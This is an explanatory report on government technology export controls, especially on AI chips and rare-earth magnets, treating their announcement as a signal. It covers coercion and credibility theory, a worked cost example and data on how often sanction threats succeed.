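# Technology control announcements as signals and the countermeasures they provoke

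## Technology controls and why governments announce them

A technology control is a government rule that bans, or requires a licence for, the transfer of a technology, material or service to a particular country, company or use. The United States built its modern system in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. China's first comprehensive export control law dates only from 2020. According to Xue Gong's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (RSIS, 2026), China has compressed eight decades of American development into little more than five years. The range of controlled technologies has also grown. The United States first restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, US officials have since extended controls to remote cloud computing and, in 2026, to foreign use of the American company Anthropic's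 most advanced AI models.

The government that threatens or imposes a control is the sender, and the government or company it aims at is the target. An announcement is any public step short of enforcement, such as a minister's warning, a legislature's debate on a bill, or a ministry's publication of a rule that will start in two months. Each announcement is also a signal, because the target learns from it something about what the sender will do.

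### Licences, blacklists and chokepoints

Most export controls are licensing rules. The exporter applies to a government agency, naming the goods and the buyer, and the agency approves, attaches conditions or refuses. Since the summer of 2023, for instance, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to ship gallium and germanium, two minor metals used in chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), exports fell sharply but did not stop, and Chinese officials used the scheme to measure how much was leaving the country and how the restriction affected industry. Licensing also lets officials tighten or loosen a control without changing the published text, because they can approve applications quickly, slowly or never.

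A blacklist restricts particular buyers rather than types of goods. The best known is the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has kept since 1997. Anyone sending a listed company goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, and for many listed companies the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so it is easier to add a company than to remove one. Until September 2025, a listed company could keep buying by setting up a legally separate subsidiary. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), or Affiliates Rule, then extended the same restrictions to any company at least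 half owned by listed companies.

Extraterritorial controls apply to goods made abroad. Under the US foreign direct product rule, a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security widened that reach in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). China made its first claim of the same kind that month, when it barred third countries from passing Chinese gallium, germanium and antimony on to the United States. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule, which would require a licence for foreign-made parts that contain Chinese rare earths or were produced with Chinese technology. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* describes this as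 a major escalation. A Carnegie Endowment paper written before the October announcement describes China's capacity to enforce such a rule worldwide as probably quite limited in the short run.

These instruments do little harm unless the sender controls something the target cannot get elsewhere. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that one country nearly monopolises and that others cannot quickly replace. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, sets three conditions for a chokepoint: one country, or a group of close allies, holds a dominant share of the market; buyers have no short-term substitute; and the sender can inflict far more harm than it suffers.

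A large market share is not enough to meet the test. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China kept its masks at home, American shelves emptied. Within a year, however, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production. On the third condition, Fishman compares the roughly $3.4 billion that China earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024 with a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. The second figure is a modelled loss and is startlingly large for such a small market, but the imbalance would remain even if the true loss were far smaller.

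### The ladder of announcement

A government takes several steps between first threatening a technology control and stopping a shipment, and most of them commit it a little further than the step before.

The lowest level of announcement is an official statement, which changes no law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its second-best chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies could not order any until several months later. That statement promised to loosen a control, but a threat to tighten one can come just as long before the rules change.

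The next stage is a bill, which shows the target what some legislators want, though the executive may want something else and many bills die. Whitford (2026), in *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race*, reported in April that several were pending in Congress, some to limit access to American chips and computing power and some aimed at chipmaking tools. A proposed rule is the rough equivalent for agencies. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a plan to restrict American support for foreign military and intelligence users. Fourteen months later the bureau still described its proposals as under review.

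A legal framework without named targets ranks higher, because the government already has the power and only has to choose whom to use it on. China's export control law is an example. The Chinese government opened a draft to public comment in 2017, and the legislature adopted the law in October 2020. Article 48 names no country but lets China act against any that endangers its security or interests by "abusing" export controls. China's unreliable entity list, a blacklist for foreign companies, also began as a framework with no companies on it.

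The next step is a published rule with a later effective date. The export control law, for example, was adopted in October 2020 and took effect some weeks later, in December. Because the target now knows what the rule covers and when it starts, this step is the most useful one for anyone who wants to stockpile.

The next stage is enforcement. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths and magnets containing them. Exports fell steeply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily shut plants.

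A government can also suspend a rule. China did this in November 2025, initially for a year, with the broad rare-earth controls it had announced the month before. Suspension means the rule does not apply for now, but the text is already written, foreign companies have studied it, and officials can bring it back with a short notice. A suspended rule therefore becomes an announcement again, and a far more definite one than a minister's remark.

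Governments sometimes bring a control into force before officially publishing it. The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, one day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. But the American Association of Exporters and Importers was already explaining the coming "50% Rule" in print by 11 July (AAEI, 2025). Companies on US restricted-party lists that saw such coverage had eleven weeks to rearrange their shareholdings before the rule took effect.

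### Denial and warning

Those eleven weeks matter because a sender can want two different things from a control. It may want denial, which means keeping the target from having some capability regardless of what the target thinks. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, described the chip controls on China this way, saying they aimed to keep as large a lead as possible. Or the sender may want to send a message. Sometimes the message is plain disapproval, but more often it comes with a demand, as either deterrence or compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an act before it happens, such as the Biden administration's warning in 2022 of "swift and severe consequences" if Russia invaded Ukraine. Compellence is a threat meant to make the target change or undo something it is already doing. Fishman's example is the Trump administration's "maximum pressure" campaign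 over Iran's nuclear programme.

Technology controls are most effective at denying access when governments give no advance notice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) says that advance publication would "create an incentive for this person to accelerate his receipt of items", and also to set up aliases and change addresses. The bureau was justifying its decision to skip the public comment period that US law normally requires, so it had a motive for putting the case strongly. Still, the Carnegie Endowment account describes much the same behavior on a national scale. It says the United States "telegraphed" its intentions on chips and then acted piecemeal, while Chinese buyers stockpiled, set up shell companies and put more effort into domestic suppliers. It blames loopholes and the lobbying that produced them, as well as the early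 notice, without separating their effects. It also reports that China's licensing of gallium and germanium in 2023 set off stockpiling before the outright ban of December 2024.

A control meant as a warning has to give notice, which would undermine a control meant to deny the target technology. The target has to know what the sender wants and have time to comply before the penalty falls, or at least a way to get the penalty lifted. The person in that 2017 notice was Shi Lirong, former chief executive of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The bureau handled ZTE itself quite differently. It put the company on the Entity List on 8 March 2016 over a scheme to re-export controlled goods to Iran through shell companies. Sixteen days later it issued a temporary licence that restored normal trade, which it then extended four times. For a year ZTE could keep buying American parts, but it risked losing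 access if the licence lapsed. By March 2017 the company had agreed to plead guilty, pay a very large penalty and accept an outside monitor, and the bureau removed it from the list in the same notice that added Shi.

The ZTE listing did almost nothing to deny the company technology, but it looks like a success as compellence. However, US authorities were pursuing a criminal case at the same time, so the result cannot be attributed to the listing alone, and Washington briefly banned exports to ZTE again in 2018.

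Fishman uses the case of Taiwan to show that the conflict between deterring China and weakening it goes beyond timing. If the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the cut-off in reserve, so that the threat is as large as possible when it is needed. If it wants China's forces to be weaker in an invasion, it should cut China off now, but that leaves it little to threaten with later. He finds both views inside the Trump administration, where Secretary of State Marco Rubio has pushed for tighter controls and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wanted China "addicted" to American chips.

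How much the sender loses by giving notice depends on what the target can do before the control takes effect. Targets respond with countermeasures: stockpiling, concealment, retaliation, or substitution, which means replacing the withheld input with domestic production, another supplier or a design that needs less of it. (Translators of Article 48 use "countermeasure" more narrowly, for retaliation alone.) Some of these are quick and some very slow. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering one year of exposed magnet rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, a small sum for the industries concerned. A new mine takes many years, so a few months' warning of a magnet ban would help greatly with stockpiling but do almost nothing to bring new mines into production.

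### Why chips and magnets

AI chips and rare-earth magnets became the main objects of these controls because each is a chokepoint that one side can use against the other. On the American side, Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's total AI computing capacity at over 60 percent, with much of the rest coming from Google and Amazon. The Chinese share is small on any measure. Huawei supplied about 3 percent of the computing power that the five largest sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, based on shipments listed in Voronoi's *Ranked*, an infographic and so a weaker source. Nvidia's lead is smaller inside China, where its share has fallen below 60 percent.

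Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and in the second quarter of 2026 it held a record 72.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The US ability to restrict AI chips therefore depends on a manufacturer in Taiwan, which the United States does not govern, so US officials rely heavily on extraterritorial rules and on allies.

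Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and their most valuable use is in strong permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, data centres and weapons. The IEA estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths that go into magnets, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the magnets. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets. Its share of refining fell to 84 percent in 2025, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

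Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of the car. China's power comes from its ability to withhold supply, because a carmaker cannot finish a car without rare earth magnets. The agency estimates that the October 2025 controls, if China enforced them in full, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, though this figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

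A target facing a threat of this size can concede, endure the loss, stockpile, build its own supply or retaliate. ZTE conceded. When the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China banned mineral exports to it the next day. Over the longer run, China has also built up its own supply. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the controls have made limited progress toward their own goals and have clearly accelerated China's existing push for self-reliance.

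## What makes a threatened control believable, and how a target chooses its answer

Before a target responds to a threat to cut off its chips or magnets, it has to guess how likely the sender is to cut off supply if the target refuses the demand, and how likely if it gives in. Most of the theory about these guesses comes from the study of war, especially nuclear deterrence. Political scientists and economists have since applied it to trade, where some parts fit better than others.

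### Threats and the assurances that go with them

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the founding texts in the 1960s. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argues that an adversary changes its behaviour because it expects more harm, and that it must be able to see what would prevent that harm. The victim "has to know what is wanted" and may need to be told what is not wanted. The threat is only half of the bargain, and the other half is an assurance, often unspoken, that the harm will not come if the victim complies.

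The sender never has to carry out a threat that works, but to keep an assurance it must hold back a control that some of its officials may badly want to use. ZTE's temporary licence was an assurance that the company could check every few months. It is hard to see an equivalent for the chip controls on China, because their purpose is to preserve a technological lead. China could satisfy that purpose only by giving up advanced chips, so it has little reason to offer any concession.

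Some threats are also easier to believe than others, and some look like bluffs whatever the sender does. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had spent the night rechecking whether that was wise. Going to war over Poland, however, was a policy decision, and an adversary can doubt a policy.

Most threatened technology controls resemble the Polish guarantee. The sender would lose sales by carrying them out, and the target knows it. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (Christensen, 2023) gives Taiwan as a clear example. China often uses economic coercion, it dislikes the party that has governed Taiwan since 2016, and Taiwan depends on the mainland economy far more than the mainland depends on Taiwan. Yet Chinese sanctions on the island have mostly hit goods such as fruit and soft drinks. About 70 percent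 of Taiwan's exports to the mainland are electronics and telecoms goods that mainland factories build into their own products, so stopping that trade would hurt China's own manufacturers.

### Paying to be believed

According to the political scientist Reiter's summary, Schelling proposed that governments make doubtful threats believable by tying their own hands, so that breaking their word becomes impossible or far too damaging. During the Cold War, for instance, governments signed binding alliance treaties or stationed small forces abroad.

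Domestic politics can also commit a leader to a threat. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a political penalty for abandoning a threat, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Oddly, publicly known military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. The outcome depends on which leader would suffer more from retreating. Fearon concludes that democracies, whose leaders answer to voters, can send clearer signals than authoritarian states.

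This implies that American threats of technology controls are more believable than Chinese ones, but there are reasons to doubt it. Party elites can also punish an authoritarian leader, which makes his threats more believable if foreigners can see it happen. Scholars who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 also found hardly any. Export rules attract less public attention than troop movements, and few voters would notice if a government quietly let a chip rule lapse. The legislators who campaigned for the rule and the exporters who want it gone would notice, but they would press the government in opposite directions.

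The exporters matter because carrying out a threat can also hurt a leader politically. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, compares the political damage from backing down with the damage from every other option, including carrying out the threat. If fighting would be more unpopular than retreating, a threat to fight loses much of its credibility. A government whose own chip designers or miners would bear the losses from a control is in a similar position, however loudly it has announced the control.

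Audience costs are one way to make a signal costly. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two general methods. Leaders can sink costs, which means spending something at the outset that they cannot recover, or tie their hands, which means they lose nothing at first but suffer later if they are challenged and do not carry out the threat. In both of Fearon's models leaders never bluff, because a step that bluffers could profitably copy would not persuade anyone. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but doing so also raises the risk of war, since a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up fighting if the other side does not yield.

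Fearon noted the puzzle that real governments sometimes bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning, so a single act both sinks costs and ties hands. Bluffing becomes possible again in a model that includes both effects. Preparations for a technology control work the same way. A sender that stockpiles foreign goods before announcing a control spends money, which looks like resolve, but the stockpile also protects it against retaliation, so even an undecided sender has reason to build one.

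Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's pair covers only two of four possible combinations. A sender can incur costs before or after it sends the signal, and the total cost may or may not depend on whether it keeps its word. The last column below illustrates each combination with examples from technology controls, which are not Quek's own.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on keeping the threat? | Possible example |
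|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mapping the target's supply chain and drafting a rule |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Staffing a licensing office for years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays if it backs down | A public deadline set by the head of government |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost if it acts | New domestic plants to use material that the sender would stop exporting |

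Quek then tested how believable people found each kind of signal. For three of the four, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one, and only a high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. Controlled experiments are indirect evidence about governments, but the result fits the intuition that a draft rule alone should not frighten anyone much, because publishing one takes officials little besides time. If a draft does alarm its target, that is probably because of what the target already believes about the sender.

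### The threat game

After a sender threatens a control, the target yields or resists. If it resists, the sender imposes the control or backs down. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concludes from games of this kind that if a target would rather concede than suffer sanctions, it has good reason to do so before they start. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and imposed sanctions should fall mainly on targets determined to resist. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou reached the same conclusion in a model published in 2004.

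A control in force is usually a threat that has already failed, so anyone who judges technology controls only by the ones in force will underrate them. It is just as easy to overrate controls by assuming that unused ones worked. A blacklist with no names on it may have deterred every company, or no company may ever have planned to do what the list forbids.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) sets out and tests a version of the game, by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers, in which the sender does not know whether a target is tough or weak. Tough targets never give in, while weak ones give in soon after the sender imposes sanctions. A weak target may still resist the threat, hoping that the sender will think it is tough and drop the matter. If the sender always dropped the matter when a target resisted, every weak target would resist. If it always imposed sanctions, no weak target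 would resist, so the sender would be punishing only tough targets and would gain nothing. In equilibrium, therefore, weak targets resist only some of the time, and the sender answers resistance with sanctions only some of the time.

Let *v* be what a weak target gains by keeping its policy, and *c* what a short spell of sanctions would cost it. The sender imposes with probability

q = v / (v + c),

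which leaves the weak target indifferent between yielding and bluffing. If *v* and *c* are both 50, the sender has to follow through half the time. If *c* rises to 150, a quarter is enough. So a sender with a strong chokepoint can keep weak targets in line while carrying out few of its threats.

The sender's own losses matter for the target's half of the equilibrium. Let *w* be the proportion of targets that are weak, *g* the value of the concession to the sender, *C* the sender's cost of a lasting control and *bC* its cost of a brief one. A weak target resists with probability

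h = C(1 − w) / [w(g − bC)].

Suppose half of all targets are weak, the concession is worth 100 to the sender, and a brief control costs the sender half as much as a lasting one. If the lasting control would cost the sender 20, weak targets resist about 22 percent of the time. If it would cost 40, they resist half the time, even though they are no stronger, because the sender has more to lose.

These predictions assume that actors calculate carefully, and Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for several of them when they tested them on recorded cases. One assumption looks especially doubtful for technology. Morgan and Miers excluded, as peculiar, a target that would yield to avoid sanctions but hold firm once they had begun. Such a target makes sense if most of the damage is immediate and lifting the sanctions would repair little of it. A manufacturer that has lost its American chips and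 redesigned its products around local ones is close to that position. It has already paid for the change, so an offer to restore supply is worth much less to it than a promise not to interrupt supply would have been a year earlier. A control may therefore be useful against such a target only while it is still a threat.

### What vagueness does

A vague threat reaches more listeners than a precise one. Article 48 of China's export control law, for example, gives any government that restricts exports to China some reason to worry. Vagueness also leaves the sender free to choose its response, since nobody can accuse a government of retreating from an action it never specified. Leaders in past crises often thought it unwise to make unambiguous commitments.

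In Fearon's account, a threat persuades because retreat would hurt the sender, so a sender that can retreat unnoticed gives the target little reason to believe it. A vague demand also fails Schelling's requirement that the victim know what is wanted. A company that cannot tell which of its dealings the sender objects to can cut back on all those that might be the problem, or it can start preparing for the worst.

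A target's response may depend on whether companies decide for themselves or the government decides for them. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two cases. In its hypothetical example, the United States threatens to withhold goods from a small European country to make it abandon technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. A firm deciding whether to drop it considers only its own loss, although each departure makes the system slightly less useful to the remaining users and so makes them easier to pressure. A government would count that harm to other users and would want more in return for giving way.

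Threatening the target government also gives Washington a way to reach firms it has little hold over. Suppose the firms that use Huawei could manage without American goods, while the firms that most need those goods have no interest in Huawei. Washington can threaten the government with harm to the dependent firms and leave the government to deal with the Huawei users.

Clayton and colleagues do not model vagueness, but their comparison suggests that a broad, vague warning should work better on companies than on states. A company can drop a risky customer at modest private cost and never learn whether it had to, while a government can see that the same warning affects hundreds of companies at once and respond with a national policy. Where the model has the United States threaten firms, it assumes that the target's government does nothing in advance. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that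 this assumption is "not innocuous", and it is the one China is least likely to satisfy.

### Why rivals give up less

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, considers targets that expect more disputes with the sender after the current one. If such a target concedes, it loses whatever it gives up and also hands the sender leverage, or a reputation for winning, that the sender can use next time. Allies expect few serious disputes and can treat a concession as a one-off. The paradox is that the expectation of future conflict makes senders keenest to threaten their adversaries and also makes those adversaries the least willing to yield.

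In the mid-1970s, the United States used economic pressure to stop its ally South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. When it confronted North Korea, an adversary, over the same issue in the early 1990s, it threatened roughly as much economic pain, but Pyongyang would not meet its demands until Washington added inducements. The United States and China plainly expect many more quarrels with each other. By Drezner's reasoning, they are likely to threaten each other often but gain little, even when the threatened loss is large.

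A threat can also change how the target sees the sender. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of this in the 1970s. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it and firm threats hold it back. In the spiral model, the rival mostly wants to be safe. It mistakes the other side's precautions for preparations to attack and takes precautions of its own, which the other side misreads in turn. Firmness therefore makes the conflict worse, while reassurance eases it.

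With technology controls, the rival's behaviour mostly does not reveal which model applies, because an ambitious China and a frightened China would both build chip factories. American spending on rare-earth mines is equally ambiguous to Beijing, since it could be insurance against another cut-off or preparation for a harder policy. Jervis thought such traps most dangerous where defensive and offensive steps look alike, and a stockpile or a domestic supply chain serves both purposes. The clearest test would be to offer a believable assurance and see whether the rival relaxes, but a sender that fears its rival is ambitious will not want to try it.

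Christensen's argument belongs partly with the spiral model. He thinks production chains crossing many borders have helped to keep the peace in East Asia, where no state has invaded another since China's attack on Vietnam in 1979, though he grants that this is difficult to prove. When China and the United States each try to depend less on the other, they remove some of that restraint. But he dates China's effort to about 2006, under the label "Indigenous Innovation", and lists American restrictions as one of several things that pushed it along, with the 2008 financial crisis, Xi Jinping's rise and the pandemic. A threat can speed up a programme that is already under way, but the programme would probably continue if the threat went away.

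### Preparing for coercion before it comes

The spiral model depends on fear and misreading. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that targets will also pull away from a sender when nobody misreads anything. Their model has one dominant power, the hegemon, and many other countries. First, each government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must either pay it or change what they buy, or else lose access to its inputs. Finally, production takes place.

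A firm accepts if it would be no worse off than it would be without the hegemon's inputs. Write *V* for its earnings with those inputs, *V°* for its earnings without them and *T* for the payment. The firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V°.

The hegemon can therefore take at most *V − V°*, and in the model it takes the full amount. The firm is left with *V°* whether it accepts or refuses.

If the hegemon will capture the whole benefit of using its product, the target's government gains nothing from letting its firms use it, but its country keeps the gain from any improvement in *V°*. The government therefore subsidises the domestic alternative and, in the simplest version of the model, bars the hegemon's product. Every country does the same, and all of them end up worse off than if none could coerce another. Clayton and colleagues describe this complete break as a stark result. In their fuller model,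 governments still have reason to move away from the hegemon's product, but not necessarily to abandon it completely.

The model covers the medium run, in which a firm that loses its supply can switch between existing sources but its country cannot build a new industry, so it has to build one before the cut-off. Unlike a surprise, a warning gives the target time to raise *V°*.

Clayton and colleagues developed the simple version for payment systems, which, like Huawei's network technology, become more useful as more people join. The reasoning should carry over to chipmaking, which has large economies of scale. But looking only at chips would miss financial services, which they find are an important source of American power over other countries. They find that China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

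They also find that power rises very steeply as a supplier approaches complete control of an input. A supplier with a 95 percent share has much more power than one with 85 percent, because the extra 10 percent available elsewhere can be enough to keep a medium-sized country going. In a standard production formula, if a buyer can substitute between suppliers with an elasticity of 2, losing a supplier that accounts for a share *x* of its spending multiplies the cost of that input by 1/(1 − *x*). At 95 percent the cost rises twentyfold, at 85 percent a little less than sevenfold, and at 50 percent it only doubles. World production shares differ from one buyer's spending shares, but by this logic the seven-point fall in China's share of rare-earth refining in 2025 could reduce its leverage by much more than 7 percent.

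A small amount of diversification can therefore give a target much of its safety, and a sender has reason to avoid provoking even that much. Clayton and colleagues show that the hegemon can gain by binding itself, for instance through an international organisation, to demand less than it could. Other countries then stay in its network and it keeps more of its power. This is the assurance Schelling described, but here the sender has its own reason to give it. Such an assurance is hard to make binding, and suspending a rule provides little of it.

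### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The target would lose 100 from a cut-off and 50 from conceding to the sender's demand. It could also spend 30 on a substitution programme that would cover a share *s* of the loss from a cut-off. If the target refuses to concede, the chance of a cut-off is *p*.

The expected cost is then 100*p* for enduring and 30 + 100*p*(1 − *s*) for building. The table compares a target that substitutes badly (*s* = 0.2) with one that substitutes well (*s* = 0.9). All but its last two rows assume that conceding removes the danger completely.

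| Situation | Endure | Concede | Build | Cheapest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, s = 0.2 | 20 | 50 | 46 | Endure |
| p = 0.2, s = 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 32 | Endure |
| p = 0.6, s = 0.2 | 60 | 50 | 78 | Concede |
| p = 0.6, s = 0.9 | 60 | 50 | 36 | Build |
| p = 0.6, s = 0.2, cut-off still 30% likely after conceding | 60 | 80 | 78 | Endure |
| p = 0.6, s = 0.9, cut-off still 30% likely after conceding | 60 | 80 | 36 | Build |

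At *p* = 0.2, neither target does anything. If the sender then gives both the same warning, with the same credibility, and raises *p* to 0.6, the poor substituter gives in and the good one builds its own supply. At this level of risk, the response switches at *s* = 2/3, so a sender that modestly misjudges the ability of the target's engineers can get the opposite of what it wanted.

More credibility sometimes helps to win a concession. A target with *s* = 0.75 endures while *p* is below 0.4, builds while *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and concedes above 0.8, because the quarter of the loss that its programme fails to cover then makes building worse than conceding. A half-believed warning is the worst kind to send this target, because it starts the programme without winning the concession. With *s* = 0.9, building costs only 40 even if the cut-off is certain, which is less than conceding would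 cost, so no threat of this size will produce a concession.

In the last two rows, the assurance is poor, and a cut-off remains 30 percent likely after compliance. A target that concedes therefore loses 50 plus an expected 30, and the poor substituter now prefers to endure. In general, conceding beats enduring only if it lowers the probability of a cut-off by more than 50 percentage points, and here it lowers it by 30. A sender can increase that reduction by making either the threat or the assurance more believable. With the residual risk at 30 percent, it would have to raise *p* above 0.8 to regain the concession.

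A vague early warning may lead a target to stockpile long before it starts building a factory, because stockpiling costs less. A programme is worth starting, rather than simply enduring the control, if it costs less than 100*ps*. At *p* = 0.2, a stockpile that covers a fifth of the loss is worth buying for anything under 4, so one that costs 3 qualifies, while the substitution programme does not.

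The example leaves out retaliation, repeated play and the sender's own losses, and each could change the answers. A target that can retaliate strongly might lower *p* from 0.6 to 0.2 without conceding or building anything. Drezner argues that repeated play increases the target's loss from conceding. If the target thinks there is an even chance that conceding will bring a second demand of the same size, its expected loss from conceding rises from 50 to 75. The poor substituter then endures even when it trusts the sender's assurance about the present dispute.

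The example assumes a value for *p*, but *p* depends partly on the sender's losses, which change as the target builds substitutes. When the target's substitution programme is half finished, the sender may drop its threat, since the control would soon achieve little and the sender's exporters would still lose sales. Or the sender may act at once, while the cut-off can still hurt the target.

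## What the record of sanction threats shows

Scholars long held that economic sanctions rarely work. The best-known survey, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, covered 1900 to 1990 and put the success rate at 34 percent, falling to 24 percent for sanctions imposed after 1973. The political scientist Robert Pape reassessed their cases and accepted only 5 percent as successes.

Both verdicts were based almost entirely on sanctions that had been imposed. Drezner points out that only five of the survey's 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and its compilers judged four of those to be complete successes. If most concessions come before sanctions start, as the threat game predicts, the survey missed most of the successes. This is selection bias, because the factors that determine which cases enter the sample also affect their outcomes.

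### Finding the threats that worked

Threats are hard to count because many are brief and the documents are often classified. Neither government wants publicity, since the target does not want to be seen giving way and the sender may want to hide a retreat or spare an ally embarrassment. Drezner avoided this problem by choosing disputes in which American law makes officials threaten openly. He assembled 195 cases: 86 over foreign trade barriers, 33 over labour standards in developing countries and 76 over environmental protection. He counted a case as a success only if the target carried out what it had promised.

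In 135 of these cases the United States only threatened sanctions, and the target made significant concessions in 67 percent of them. In the other 60 it imposed sanctions, and the rate was 42 percent. Threats alone succeeded more often in all three groups, but the evidence is stronger in some than in others. In trade disputes the rates were 56 percent for threats and 33 percent for imposed sanctions, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance even by a lenient test. The labour comparison depends on only seven cases of imposed sanctions, all of which failed. In environmental disputes the rates were 92 and 53 percent, and many of the targets that held out until sanctions were imposed changed course within days, once they saw that the United States was not bluffing.

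Disputes over fishing rules and import quotas are very different from disputes over missiles. Drezner argued that security disputes may well produce fewer concessions overall, but that most of those concessions should still come before sanctions are imposed. He also had some evidence from Russia's dealings with other countries in the 1990s. A standard list included five cases of Russian economic pressure, two of them successful. His own count, which included threats, had 39 cases, with a success rate of 59 percent.

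### Sixty years of threats

Testing the idea more widely required a new data set, usually called TIES. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) describe how they built it in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. Researchers searched news archives and newspaper indexes for terms such as "embargoes" and "export controls", then summarized each case that seemed to qualify. Coders used the summaries to record the sender, the target, the demand, the expected costs and the outcome. For some cases, two or more people did the same work so the team could check whether they agreed.

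A threat counts if the sender declares that sanctions are possible and identifies the behaviour it objects to, so even an official's remark or a draft bill can be enough. A case ends when the target satisfies the sender, when the sender gives up, or when a year passes without further mention of the threat.

The data set has 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. Under the strict definition of success, which requires the target to give in at least partly, 384 cases succeeded. That is 27 percent of all cases, or 37.5 percent of the 1,024 whose outcome the coders could establish. The relaxed definition also counts negotiated settlements, which raises the total to 576 successes and the rates to 41 and 56 percent. The sender usually gives something up in a settlement too, so these higher rates are not the share of targets that backed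 down. For example, a truce in which two governments each suspend a control would count as a success for the sender under the relaxed definition.

Of the 576 successes, 262 (45 percent) came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. The threat-stage share fits the theory poorly and is well below the 78 percent in Drezner's data. It may be lower partly because many targets had no chance to concede early. In an older version of the data, covering 1971 to 2000, about a third of imposed sanctions followed no recorded threat, though some senders may have made threats in private.

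The table compares success rates at the two stages. Its last column shows the share of all threats that led the target to give in before any sanction was imposed. For Drezner's cases, this share is calculated on the assumption that a threat preceded every imposed sanction, as the procedures he studied normally required.

| Data | Success where the sender only threatened | Success where it imposed sanctions | Success of the threat, out of all threats |
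|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner: US trade, labour and environmental disputes | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 90 of 195 (46%) |
| Morgan and colleagues: all cases, relaxed definition | 262 of 567 (46%) | 314 of 845 (37%) | Not reported |
| Morgan and Kobayashi: cases with a recorded threat, strict definition | 134 of 340 (39%) | 93 of 285 (33%) | 134 of 625 (21%) |

The record does not show that governments should threaten sanctions and never impose them, even though threats look better than sanctions in every row. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample of 625 threats, 134 targets gave in and 491 held out. Senders then imposed sanctions on 285 of the 491, and 93 of those targets gave in. The threat alone had failed with all 93, and they conceded only after sanctions were imposed.

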